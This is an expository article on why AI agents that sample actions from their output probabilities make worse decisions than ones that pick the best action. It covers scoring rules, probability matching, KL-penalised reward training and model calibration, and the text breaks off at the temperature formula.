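# Separating belief reporting from action selection in AI agents that act by sampling

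## How does stating a probability differ from choosing an action?

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. A chatbot writes its replies by drawing continuations at random according to those probabilities. Developers also use such models to build agents, which run commands, place orders or move pieces in a game by generating text that names the action. An agent may have to report how likely something is, as well as decide what to do. A good forecast gives probabilities that agree with the facts, which usually means spreading them over several outcomes, while getting good results from a decision usually means settling on one action. If an agent uses a single set of probabilities for both, it may take each action about as often as it expects that action to be right. This makes its decisions worse, and elementary probability theory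 is enough to work out by how much.

### From tokens to actions

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the model's predictive distribution, a term that also covers the probabilities it gives to whole answers or to events. The probability of a longer passage is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on to the end.

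Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, objects to the common phrase "predict the next best word" because the model supplies a whole distribution rather than a best word. Selecting a word to add to the text is "a separate decision problem". The usual solution is sampling, which means drawing a token at random according to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares this to a dart landing at random on a line of length one, divided into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. A token with probability 0.45 fills 45% of the line, so it may be the most likely token, but the dart will still miss it 55% of the time. The program adds the selected token to the text and samples again. Conversational systems in 2026 normally work this way, with some adjustment to the distribution before sampling.

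Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token instead of sampling, but it can miss the most probable complete answer. Suppose an agent's reply begins with "wait" (probability 0.4) or "move" (0.6), and "left" and "right" are equally likely to follow "move". Greedy decoding picks "move" and then a direction, which gives an action with probability 0.3, even though "wait" had probability 0.4.

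A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a language model fits this definition if the text so far is treated as the situation and the next token as the action. For an agent, the tokens matter less than the actions they lead to. In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2025), agents play simple grid games. A template turns what the agent observes into a prompt, the model samples a text, and a parsing function extracts a move (up, down, left or right). The probability that the agent goes left is therefore the combined probability of all the texts that the parser reads as "left". Because the text is sampled, the same agent facing the same board may go left on one run and right on the next.

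A model can also state a probability as text, such as by writing "70%" when asked how likely it is to rain tomorrow. This reported probability may differ from the probability that the same model would answer "yes" when asked whether it will rain. Reported probabilities are calibrated if events occur about as often as reported, so that it rains on about 70% of the days for which the model wrote "70%".

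### Why the true probability scores best

A model learns its predictive distribution through training that maximises the logarithm of the probability it gives to each actual next token, summed over the training text. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, illustrates this with the phrase "The quick brown fox", where training raises the probability that the model gives to "jumps" as the next word.

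Forecasters had studied this quantity long before, as one example of a scoring rule, a formula that scores a forecast once the outcome is known. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the subject to 1950, when Brier looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Brier's rule was the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Six years later, McCarthy clearly stated the condition that such a rule must meet. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they really hold, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score.

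The logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, or log score, is strictly proper, and for an event that either happens or doesn't the proof takes a few lines. Let the true probability be p and the stated one q. The forecaster scores ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not, so the expected score is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of the expected score with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero at q = p and negative when q is above p. The expected score therefore has a single peak, at the true probability. The same holds for more than two outcomes. Stating a distribution Q when the truth is P lowers the expected score, compared with stating P, by the sum of P ln(P/Q) over the outcomes. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. Training on the log score thus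 pushes a model's predictive distribution towards the frequencies of continuations in text like its training data.

Scoring forecasters by the probability itself, rather than its logarithm, would give them 0.7 of a point if they said 70% and the event happened. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that this rule is improper. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is a straight line in q. When p is above one half, the line rises all the way to q = 1, so a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting 100%. The same formula also gives the success rate of an agent that acts by sampling.

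### What sampling the forecast costs

A shuffled pack of cards is 70% blue and 30% red. An agent must name the colour of the next card and earns one point if it is right. If it says "blue" with probability q, it is right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). The table shows q both as a stated probability and as the rate at which the agent chooses "blue".

| q (for blue) | Expected log score of q as a forecast | Correct guesses with q as a policy |
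|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 50% |
| 0.7 | −0.61 | 58% |
| 0.9 | −0.76 | 66% |
| 0.99 | −1.39 | 69.6% |
| 1 | minus infinity | 70% |

The forecast is best at q = 0.7 and the policy at q = 1, so an agent that uses a single number can't be best at both. Moving q from 0.7 towards 1 improves its guesses but worsens its forecasts, and at q = 1 the first red card brings an infinite penalty. The same q is best in both columns only if the colour is certain, or if the two colours are equally likely and every policy therefore guesses equally well.

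The argument also applies outside card games. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with a walker who puts the chance of rain at 60%. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

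If the walker randomises, taking the umbrella with probability q, the expected utility is 5q + 4(1 − q). In general, a policy's expected utility is the average of its actions' expected utilities, weighted by how often it picks each one. An average can't be higher than the largest value in it. As a reader points out in a comment under the essay *Lawful Uncertainty*, at least one of the options a random rule chooses between must do as well as the rule does on average. Always choosing a best action therefore maximises expected utility. If several actions tie for best, any mixture of them is equally good.

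This proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the payoff depends on the action taken and not on the probabilities it was sampled from, which fails against an opponent who can study the agent's habits. The second is that the action provides no useful information for later choices. An agent that still has to learn which option is best may gain by trying several, and Thompson sampling does this with deliberate randomness.

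Where the assumptions hold, sampling from an accurate forecast amounts to probability matching, which means choosing each option as often as it is expected to be right. In *Lawful Uncertainty*, Yudkowsky (2008) quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes on experiments with this kind of blue and red pack, in which many people matched. A matcher says "blue" on 70% of trials and is right on 70% of those, and says "red" on 30% and is right on 30% of those. The matcher's overall accuracy is therefore 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, compared with 0.70 for someone who always says "blue".

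Yudkowsky suspects that betting on blue every time doesn't occur to people because the cards are mixed, so it seems natural to mix the bets too. He answers, "A random key does not open a random lock." People who mixed their bets might say they were looking for a pattern in the sequence, but they could have done that while still betting on blue. Someone with a theory that the next card is red can privately note that prediction, bet on blue, and see whether the prediction was right. The prediction tests a belief and the bet is a choice of action, so the two don't have to match.

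When there are two options and the likelier one has probability p, matching lowers the success rate by (2p − 1)(1 − p) compared with always choosing the likelier option. This loss is zero at p = 0.5, peaks at 12.5 percentage points at p = 0.75, and returns to zero at p = 1. The matcher makes 2p times as many errors as the maximiser, though, and this ratio grows with confidence. An agent that is correctly 99% sure fails 1% of the time if it takes the likelier option and 1.98% of the time if it samples. Over a task of 100 such steps, each independent and necessary, the maximiser finishes without an error 37% of the time and the matcher 14%.

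With several options of probability p₁, p₂ and so on, the matcher is right with probability p₁² + p₂² + … and the maximiser with probability equal to the largest p. The sum of squares can't exceed the largest p, because replacing one factor in each square with the largest p never lowers the sum, and the new sum equals the largest p. An appendix to *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) proves this and also shows that the matcher never makes more than twice as many errors as the maximiser. If one option has probability 0.55 and nine have 0.05 each, the maximiser is right 55% of the time and the matcher only 32.5%, because 45% of the matcher's choices go to options that are each right only 5% of the time.

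Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, describe the same conflict in language models, between estimating a distribution and predicting a response. They observe that a model predicts a biased coin most accurately by putting all its probability on the likelier side, and that calibrating the model to the data makes its predictions worse. The standard solution, they write, is to leave the learned distribution unchanged and apply a decision function, which is a rule that takes the whole distribution and returns one answer.

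Sampling is not always a mistake. Aboulalaâ defends it for writing text, arguing that a continuation that is correct in 45% of similar contexts should appear 45% of the time, and that a program that always wrote it would over-represent it. This argument is sound if the aim is to produce text that resembles the language, but it doesn't support sampling when each output is an attempt to get something right.

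### Why the likeliest outcome can be the wrong guide

In most decisions, one kind of error is worse than another, so an agent should not always act on the most probable outcome. Doing so works in the card game because every wrong guess is equally bad.

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability 0.2. Leaving the disease untreated causes 100 units of harm, and treating a healthy patient causes 10. Treating a sick patient or leaving a healthy one untreated causes none. No further test is available, so the doctor must decide whether to treat based on this forecast alone. The doctor might follow any of three rules.

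Suppose a doctor believes a patient has a 0.2 probability of being ill. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of 10, and not treating an ill one incurs a loss of 100. The doctor could use one of three rules to choose an action. One is to sample the forecast, which means drawing an outcome at random according to its probability and doing what would be right if it were true. The doctor then treats with probability 0.2. Another is to act on the most likely outcome. The patient is probably healthy, so the doctor doesn't treat. A third is to maximise expected utility, which here means choosing the action with the lower average loss. The average loss is 0.8 × 10 = 8 for treating and 0.2 × 100 = 20 for not treating, so the doctor treats. Sampling has an average loss of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 20 = 17.6.

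| Rule | Patients treated | Average cost | Errors per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample the forecast | a random 20% | 17.6 | 160 missed cases, 160 needless treatments |
| Act on the likeliest outcome | none | 20 | 200 missed cases |
| Maximise expected utility | all | 8 | 800 needless treatments |

Acting on the most likely outcome, which here means treating nobody, has the highest expected loss. Sampling does better because it treats some of the sick by chance. Treating everybody has the lowest expected loss, even though the doctor acts as if every patient were ill and is wrong about that four times out of five. Ranking the rules by accuracy reverses the order. Acting on the most likely outcome is right 80% of the time, sampling 68% and treating everybody 20%.

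Probability matching and acting on the most likely outcome are therefore separate mistakes. Probability matching loses some of the benefit by mixing a good action with a worse one, even if the agent has weighed the consequences correctly. Acting on the most likely outcome avoids this mixing but ignores the consequences. Greedy decoding can correct at most the first mistake. If a model's output distribution is a forecast of whether the patient is ill, greedy decoding picks "healthy" because it is more likely, and the patient is sent home regardless of how harmful a missed illness would be.

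Aboulalaâ makes the related point that choosing the most probable output solves a decision problem in which every error has a loss of one and a correct answer has a loss of zero. This loss is strange for whole texts, because a reply that differs from the ideal one by a comma would be as bad as nonsense. An alternative called minimum Bayes risk decoding draws a number of texts from the model, scores each candidate by its average similarity to them, and outputs the candidate with the highest average. The method uses sampling only to estimate the forecast, not to select the output.

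Medicine has a long-standing formula for choosing between two actions. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, review a model by Pauker and Kassirer in which a doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. If B = 100 and H = 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so the doctor should treat a patient with a 20% probability of disease even though the patient is probably healthy. The doctor could safely act on the more likely outcome only if B and H were equal, which would make the threshold one half.

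Djulbegovic and colleagues add that clinicians have not widely used the model, because its thresholds often look implausibly far from those that doctors apply in practice. They argue that this is partly because users count the same harm twice, once in the probability of disease and once in the value assigned to its outcome. The formula gives good thresholds only if its utilities are accurate, and a forecast does not contain them. In the umbrella example, the walker might instead value carrying the umbrella at 4, getting wet at 2 and walking free and dry at 8. The ranking of the outcomes and the 60% chance of rain are unchanged, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should now leave it instead of taking it.

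*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses three forms of instruction to give an agent this missing information: act if the probability is above 33%, count a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet at odds of two to one. The three are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected utility.

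## Are a language model's output probabilities forecasts or choices?

In the card game, the agent's probabilities were forecasts of the next card. A language model's output probabilities are for text, and what we can infer from them about the world depends on how developers trained the model and how the user phrases the request. Wagner and Abend distinguish three distributions that a user might want from one model, and argue that researchers often measure one and interpret it as another.

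### Three distributions for one coin

For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the event distribution is 60% heads and 40% tails. The completion distribution gives the probability of each way a piece of human writing might continue. Writers mention heads more often than tails, and models tend to favour heads even when the prompt states that the coin is fair. A model continuing "I tossed the coin and it landed on" might give heads 75%, which could be a good forecast of what people write but a poor one of the coin. When somebody asks a model to guess an unseen toss, it should use the response distribution, which puts 100% on heads because saying "heads" every time is right most often.

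The differences also matter outside coin tossing. Language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of yellow bananas. If 10% of people say that the Earth is flat, a model that reproduces the spread of opinion will say so in one conversation out of ten, possibly with complete confidence.

Each distribution corresponds to a stage of training and a way of prompting. Pretraining, the long first stage on ordinary text, aims at the completion distribution, which a user gets by supplying the start of a text with no instruction. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on example requests paired with good responses. Asking the tuned model a question should produce the response distribution, especially if the prompt includes a few worked examples.

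| What the user wants | Training | Way of asking | Ideal result for the 60% coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text like human writing | Pretraining | Supply the start of a text | Heads as often as writers report it |
| The best answer | Instruction tuning | Ask for a prediction | "Heads" every time |
| The probabilities of events | Instruction tuning | Ask for a stated probability | "60%" |

Supervised instruction tuning can produce choices rather than forecasts, even though it uses the same log score as pretraining. Wagner and Abend explain this by what the writers of the training text knew. If the writers saw the result of flipping a coin with a 60% chance of heads and reported it faithfully, the best forecast of their text is 60% "heads". If they had to guess the result, and guessed sensibly, they all wrote "heads", so the best forecast is 100% "heads". A model can therefore forecast text accurately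 and still put all its probability on one answer, because the people who wrote the text were making choices.

A model can also be unsure of an answer and still give the same answer every time. Wagner and Abend consider a question about someone's date of birth, where one model gives only a date and another adds that it isn't sure. If the aim is accuracy, both should give their most probable date every time and express any doubt in words. Wagner and Abend therefore reject studies that treat the probability of generating an answer as the model's confidence in it, and they are not surprised that instruction tuning makes these probabilities look badly calibrated.

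That argument is about what the probabilities should be, given the purpose. Wagner and Abend think that, of the common ways to use a model, only asking it to state a probability has the right aim for someone who wants to know how likely events are. But the stated numbers need not add up to one, and a model may state them badly.

### Writing a word as a decision

If selecting a word is a separate decision problem, as Aboulalaâ holds, it needs utilities. *The Optimal Predictor Machine generates text* (2025), a chapter of a course on decision-making for AI engineers, discusses what those utilities should be. The obvious choice is 1 for the correct next word and 0 for any other, but a sentence could continue in many ways, so it isn't clear what makes a word "correct".

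The chapter tests these utilities on a tiny model built from the 1,904 three-token sequences in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The model calculates probabilities for the next token from the previous two. With utilities of 1 and 0, the program always picks the likeliest token, and it soon falls into a loop about the right to freedom of opinion and expression, because a repeated pair of tokens always gets the same continuation. When the program samples instead, the text moves on through working conditions, freedom of movement and the presumption of innocence. The chapter recommends sampling if the goal is text that "looks natural", but it describes its reasoning as heuristic and does not derive the rule from expected utility.

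When the goal is to produce natural-looking text, the value depends on how often words and phrases appear across the whole run of text. The proof that an agent should always take a best action doesn't cover this goal, so sampling from an accurate completion distribution is the right action. The proof still applies to a question with one correct answer.

An agent's output usually involves both a choice of answer or action and a choice of wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" give the same answer, so sampling among them does no harm, but sampling between "Paris" and "Lyon" can produce a wrong answer. Similarly, an agent can vary how it explains a command without varying the command, but ordinary sampling varies both.

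### The optimum of reward training

After instruction tuning, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model samples answers, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. The reward function may be another model that predicts which of two texts people would prefer, or an automatic check of whether a maths answer is correct.

If a model gives answer y with probability π(y) and receives reward r(y) for it, its average reward is the sum of π(y)r(y) over all answers. Plain reward training maximises this sum, so the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse". Trying out more answers during training would not prevent it, and neither would a reward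 function that captured human preferences perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the collapse to the objective rather than to poor exploration.

Korbak and colleagues regard collapse as a defect, since a model that only ever writes one text is useless for most writing. For an agent that has to pick the right command, collapse gives the same result as always betting on blue. They acknowledge that one could argue only the best output matters in translation or summarisation. They reply that a full distribution still lets people measure the model's uncertainty, and that methods such as minimum Bayes risk decoding need one to find a good output.

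The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, π₀. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the original, multiplied by a number β that sets its strength. Training then maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Define a target distribution

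π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Because r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), both terms of J fit inside one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/(π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))) = −β KL(π, π*) + β ln Z.

Z doesn't depend on the policy π, so training can improve J only by shrinking the divergence between π and π*. That divergence is smallest only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using calculus. Its derivation implies that at the optimum r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the same for every answer, so shifting a little probability from one answer to another doesn't increase J.

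Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often, and the better one has a reward of 1 and the other 0. At the optimum, the better answer is exp(1/β) times as likely as the other. With β = 1, this ratio is about 2.72, a split of 73% to 27%. This split scores J = 0.62, compared with 0.50 for leaving the model unchanged. Always giving the better answer scores only 0.31, because the penalty of 0.69 outweighs the additional reward. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000, and the model gives the better answer over 99.99% of the time.

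| β | Better answer at the optimum, from a start of 50% | Better answer at the optimum, from a start of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 45.1% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 94.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 99.96% |

If the original model rarely gives the better answer, a strong penalty leaves the worse one more likely even after perfect training. The two answers are equally likely at β = 1/ln 9, or about 0.46. Above that value, an agent that always picks the trained model's most probable answer will always pick the worse one. The output probabilities depend on both what the original model tended to write and how much reward each answer earns, so neither sampling from them nor picking the most probable answer is guaranteed to give the best action.

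In practice β is often very small, and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use a common value of 0.001. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely. They also point out that answers with equal rewards keep their ratio from the original model whatever β is, so a correct solution that was 15 times as common as another stays 15 times as common. Their remedy gives the rarer good answers a small reward bonus, sized to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum.

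The formula also shows how training changes a forecast. Suppose the original model guesses the colour of the next card and is calibrated, so it says "blue" 70% of the time for a pack that is 70% blue. If each correct guess earns a reward of 1, "blue" earns 0.7 on average and "red" earns 0.3, a difference of 0.4. With β = 0.1, the trained model says "blue" 99.2% of the time. For packs that are 60%, 80% and 90% blue, it says "blue" 91.7%, 99.94% and 99.996% of the time. These output probabilities are close to ideal as a policy, and they keep the order of the original forecasts, but most of them are now just below 100%, so anyone who read them as forecasts would be badly misled.

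Training does not always reach this optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. As β shrinks, the formula's target becomes the original model with its incorrect answers removed, which preserves the variety among the correct ones. But a network that writes one token at a time may be unable to match this target exactly, and can more easily learn to repeat one correct answer. With β = 0.001, getting 1% of answers wrong reduces the expected reward by 0.01. Collapsing onto one answer that made up 5% of the original model's correct output adds a smaller penalty of β ln 20, or about 0.003. Training therefore tends towards the collapsed policy, although this is a qualitative prediction and not a theorem about every network.

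Many developers now leave the penalty out. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that without it, output diversity keeps falling as training continues. Including the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers accuracy on the training tasks. It helps most if the original model is already capable, but it can hold learning back if that model is weak.

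### A Bayesian reading of the penalty

Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum as Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how strongly the evidence favours it, then rescales the results to add up to one. Here the hypotheses are texts, the prior is the original model π₀, and exp(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence for text y. In the example with β = 1, the two answers are equally likely under the prior and the evidence favours one by 2.72 to 1, so the posterior is 73% to 27%. The posterior is the distribution of texts that the original model would write, given that they are good by the reward's standard. Reward training with a penalty adjusts the network towards the closest approximation to this posterior that it can express.

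This reading separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. Suppose developers want a chatbot never to swear but otherwise to write as before. The target is the original distribution with every text that contains a swear word removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. They could train a model towards this target, or keep the original model and resample whenever a reply contains a swear word. Rewarding clean text without penalizing departures from the original distribution could leave the chatbot repeating a single inoffensive sentence.

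Korbak and colleagues argue that this kind of training succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Some methods that match a target without being equivalent to reinforcement learning work about as well, while maximising reward without the penalty makes text degenerate. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on practical settings and does not explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence during training. Korbak's later thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), shows that training from human feedback is a special case of distribution matching.

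In the example, the reward function ranks the favoured answer higher with certainty. The posterior gives that answer only 73% because the penalty discourages departures from the original model, not because there is a 27% chance that the other answer is better. Sampling from this posterior makes sense if the aim is good writing in the style of the original. But if the output is an action and the reward measures everything that matters, an agent that samples makes the worse choice 27% of the time.

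On the Bayesian account, the penalty protects against collapse, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues hold that the penalised objective is itself designed to collapse. Both positions follow from the same formula, because a large β keeps the posterior close to a varied prior, while a small β makes the evidence so strong that one answer gets almost all the probability.

### Training a model to keep several good answers

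Some researchers deliberately train models to sample in proportion to a function of the reward. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, were an early method for this, used to build objects such as candidate drug molecules piece by piece. Training adjusts the probabilities of the construction steps until the model produces each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. If only two molecules were possible, with rewards of 3 and 1, the model should produce them 75% and 25% of the time. A reward maximiser would produce only the one with reward 3, which is a poor way to find candidates if the reward is a rough estimate and laboratory tests will follow.

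*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* gets the same proportions by dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome. This gives rare outcomes more weight relative to common ones. Training reaches equilibrium when reward divided by probability is the same for every outcome, so each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied the idea of flow to reasoning in language models. For a question x and a sampled answer y, their training reduces the square of

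ln Z(x) + ln π(y) − b r(y) − ln π₀(y),

where b sets how sharply the target favours high rewards, and a small extra network learns Z(x) for each question. If the expression is zero for every answer, then π(y) equals π₀(y) exp(b r(y))/Z(x). This is the optimum of KL-penalised reward training again, with b in place of 1/β. The contrast that Zhu and colleagues draw between matching and maximising is therefore mainly one of how they train and how sharp the target is.

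They also divide the log-probabilities by the answer's length, because otherwise answers of thousands of tokens make the updates explode. If all answers have length L, this keeps the form of the target but multiplies the exponent by L, so a model that reached the target would strongly favour any answer with a higher reward. The variety would remain mostly among answers with equal rewards.

Zhu and colleagues compared FlowRL with two standard reward-maximising methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far each update can move the policy, and uses a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces that network by sampling a group of answers to each question and favouring those that score above the group's average. The researchers trained models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on maths problems, then sampled 16 answers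 to each problem in six tests. The larger model's accuracy averaged 48.4% with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. On one of the tests, a set of competition problems called AMC 2023, the larger model scored higher with GRPO (76.9%) than with FlowRL (73.8%).

*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that FlowRL's extra network contributed almost nothing. Replacing its output with random noise changed average accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter model from 35.6% to 36.2%. The network also made training unstable, with very large updates at 55 of 421 steps. GFlowRL instead estimates ln Z from the group of answers that GRPO already samples, and limits the effect of outliers.

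| Training method | Maths accuracy (7B model) | LiveCodeBench accuracy (7B model) | Codeforces rating (7B model) | Diversity score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 32.0% | 35.1% | 1403 | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 32.8% | 1314 | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 37.4% | 1549 | 2.64 |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 38.6% | 1646 | 3.93 |

The last column shows another language model's rating of how different the sampled solutions were. Accuracy rose along with diversity. On one geometry problem that Zhu and colleagues describe, the GRPO-trained model applied the same inequality three times and got stuck, while the FlowRL-trained model assumed that two sides of the box were equal, derived a cubic equation and solved it. GFlowRL also worked on a model with 235 billion parameters, where FlowRL failed to converge, but it scored only slightly higher than GRPO there (83.4% against 82.4%).

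It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from matching a distribution. Removing the limit on outliers, a stabilising device, lowered GFlowRL's maths accuracy from 40.9% to 37.0%, which is nearly half of its lead over GRPO. Random noise also worked as well as FlowRL's learned normaliser, so the theory behind that normaliser can't explain FlowRL's results.

Sampling varied derivations is consistent with the argument for always taking a best action. If ten derivations lead to the same correct answer, they are equally good, and so is any mixture of them. Variety can also help training discover a derivation it would otherwise miss. A diversity score does not measure whether an answer's frequency matches its probability of being correct, so that requires a separate test.

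### Sampling frequencies before and after reward training

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues ran that test on more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They sampled 50 answers to each question without sharpening or flattening the model's distribution, and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. If a model is calibrated, then among questions where the largest group holds 70% of the samples, that group's answer is right for 70% of the questions.

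Models that had only been pretrained were nearly always well calibrated when they answered immediately, in a word or a sentence. This held for both trivia and maths, and for large models as well as those with under a billion parameters. After instruction tuning, many models were overconfident. Three versions of Mistral 7B help to separate the causes. The pretrained version and a version with supervised instruction tuning were both better calibrated than a third that developers had tuned further on human preferences. That further tuning used direct preference optimisation, which, unlike pretraining and supervised tuning, does not use the log score.

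Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the calibration of pretrained models to the log score, which pretraining optimizes. Suppose that, on some class of questions, a model gives its top answer 70% probability but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would improve the log score. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement, as long as the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. Reward training gives no comparable reason to expect calibration, though it doesn't rule it out.

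These results limit Wagner and Abend's argument. The pretrained models were prompted with worked question-and-answer examples, which should bring out the response distribution, yet their answers were spread out like forecasts. Wagner and Abend's point about what writers knew offers a likely reason. People who write down the answer to a trivia question have usually looked it up, so they resemble the witness who saw the coin land. The model's uncertainty is then about which answer those writers gave, and an honest forecast of that answer is calibrated. Output probabilities can therefore work as confidence before reward training, even if nobody should expect them to afterwards.

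Pretrained models were also poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering maths questions, this time because they were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples. An agent that acted on a single sample would therefore be wrong more often than if it sampled many times and gave its most common answer.

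*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised tuning with GRPO on three Qwen3 models that had already been post-trained. The paper measures the probability of the single token that states the decision, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe". To calculate calibration error, it groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. The table shows results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and on judging whether prompts are safe (OpenAI Moderation).

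| Model | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA calibration error | Moderation accuracy | Moderation calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.5% | 16.8 | 81.8% | 17.3 |
| After supervised tuning | 81.3% | 6.0 | 88.1% | 3.9 |
| After GRPO | 83.8% | 14.8 | 88.8% | 10.7 |

GRPO produced the most accurate decisions, while supervised tuning produced by far the best-calibrated ones. GRPO lowered the calibration error somewhat, but mostly because accuracy rose while confidence stayed close to 100%. In these experiments, reward training did not correct the existing overconfidence.

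Yaldiz and colleagues trace the overconfidence to the written reasoning. The model has usually reached its decision in the reasoning before it generates the decision token, so the token only repeats that decision. A model could conclude "Safe" on seven runs out of ten and "Unsafe" on three, and still give the final token a probability of 99% on every run. The token's probability is then a poor guide both to the chance that the decision is right and to how often the agent would repeat it. Nakkiran and colleagues' method of sampling whole answers avoids this problem but requires many more runs.

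Confidence can also rise during reward training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during GRPO training on maths problems. Average confidence on competition questions rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, while calibration got worse. This narrowing resembles what the formula predicts for the card packs, where forecasts from 70% to 90% all end up above 99%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) observes that rewarding only correctness encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain, because a wrong guess scores no lower than admitting doubt.

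The wording of the question also matters. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the pretrained Llama 2 with its chat version by asking the same questions in different words. The pretrained model was well calibrated on each wording separately. In the chat model, changes in wording accounted for a larger share of the variation in answers, so repeated samples from one prompt can make it look more certain than it is.

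Developers who try to restore calibration have to decide which probability to calibrate. Yaldiz and colleagues add a training term that adjusts the decision token directly, which cuts calibration error by up to 9 points while keeping GRPO's accuracy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead rewards agreement among sampled answers in a way that makes agreement track correctness, so that how often the model samples an answer indicates its confidence in that answer.

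Calibrated sampling frequencies are useful to a system that draws many answers before it acts, but they lead an agent that acts on a single sample to probability match. If two possible answers have probabilities of 70% and 30%, one sample is right 58% of the time, as in the card game. The majority answer from 11 independent samples is right about 67% of the time, close to the 70% from always giving the likelier answer.

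## What does temperature change about an agent's choices?

Voting over many answers brings an agent close to its most likely answer but takes many runs. Adjusting the temperature takes less computation. Temperature is a single number that sharpens or flattens the model's distribution before the program draws each token. Lowering it corrects probability matching when the guess is one token long. But an agent's actions usually take several tokens and often follow pages of reasoning, which makes the effect much harder to predict.

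### The formula

If token i has probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the program draws it with probability

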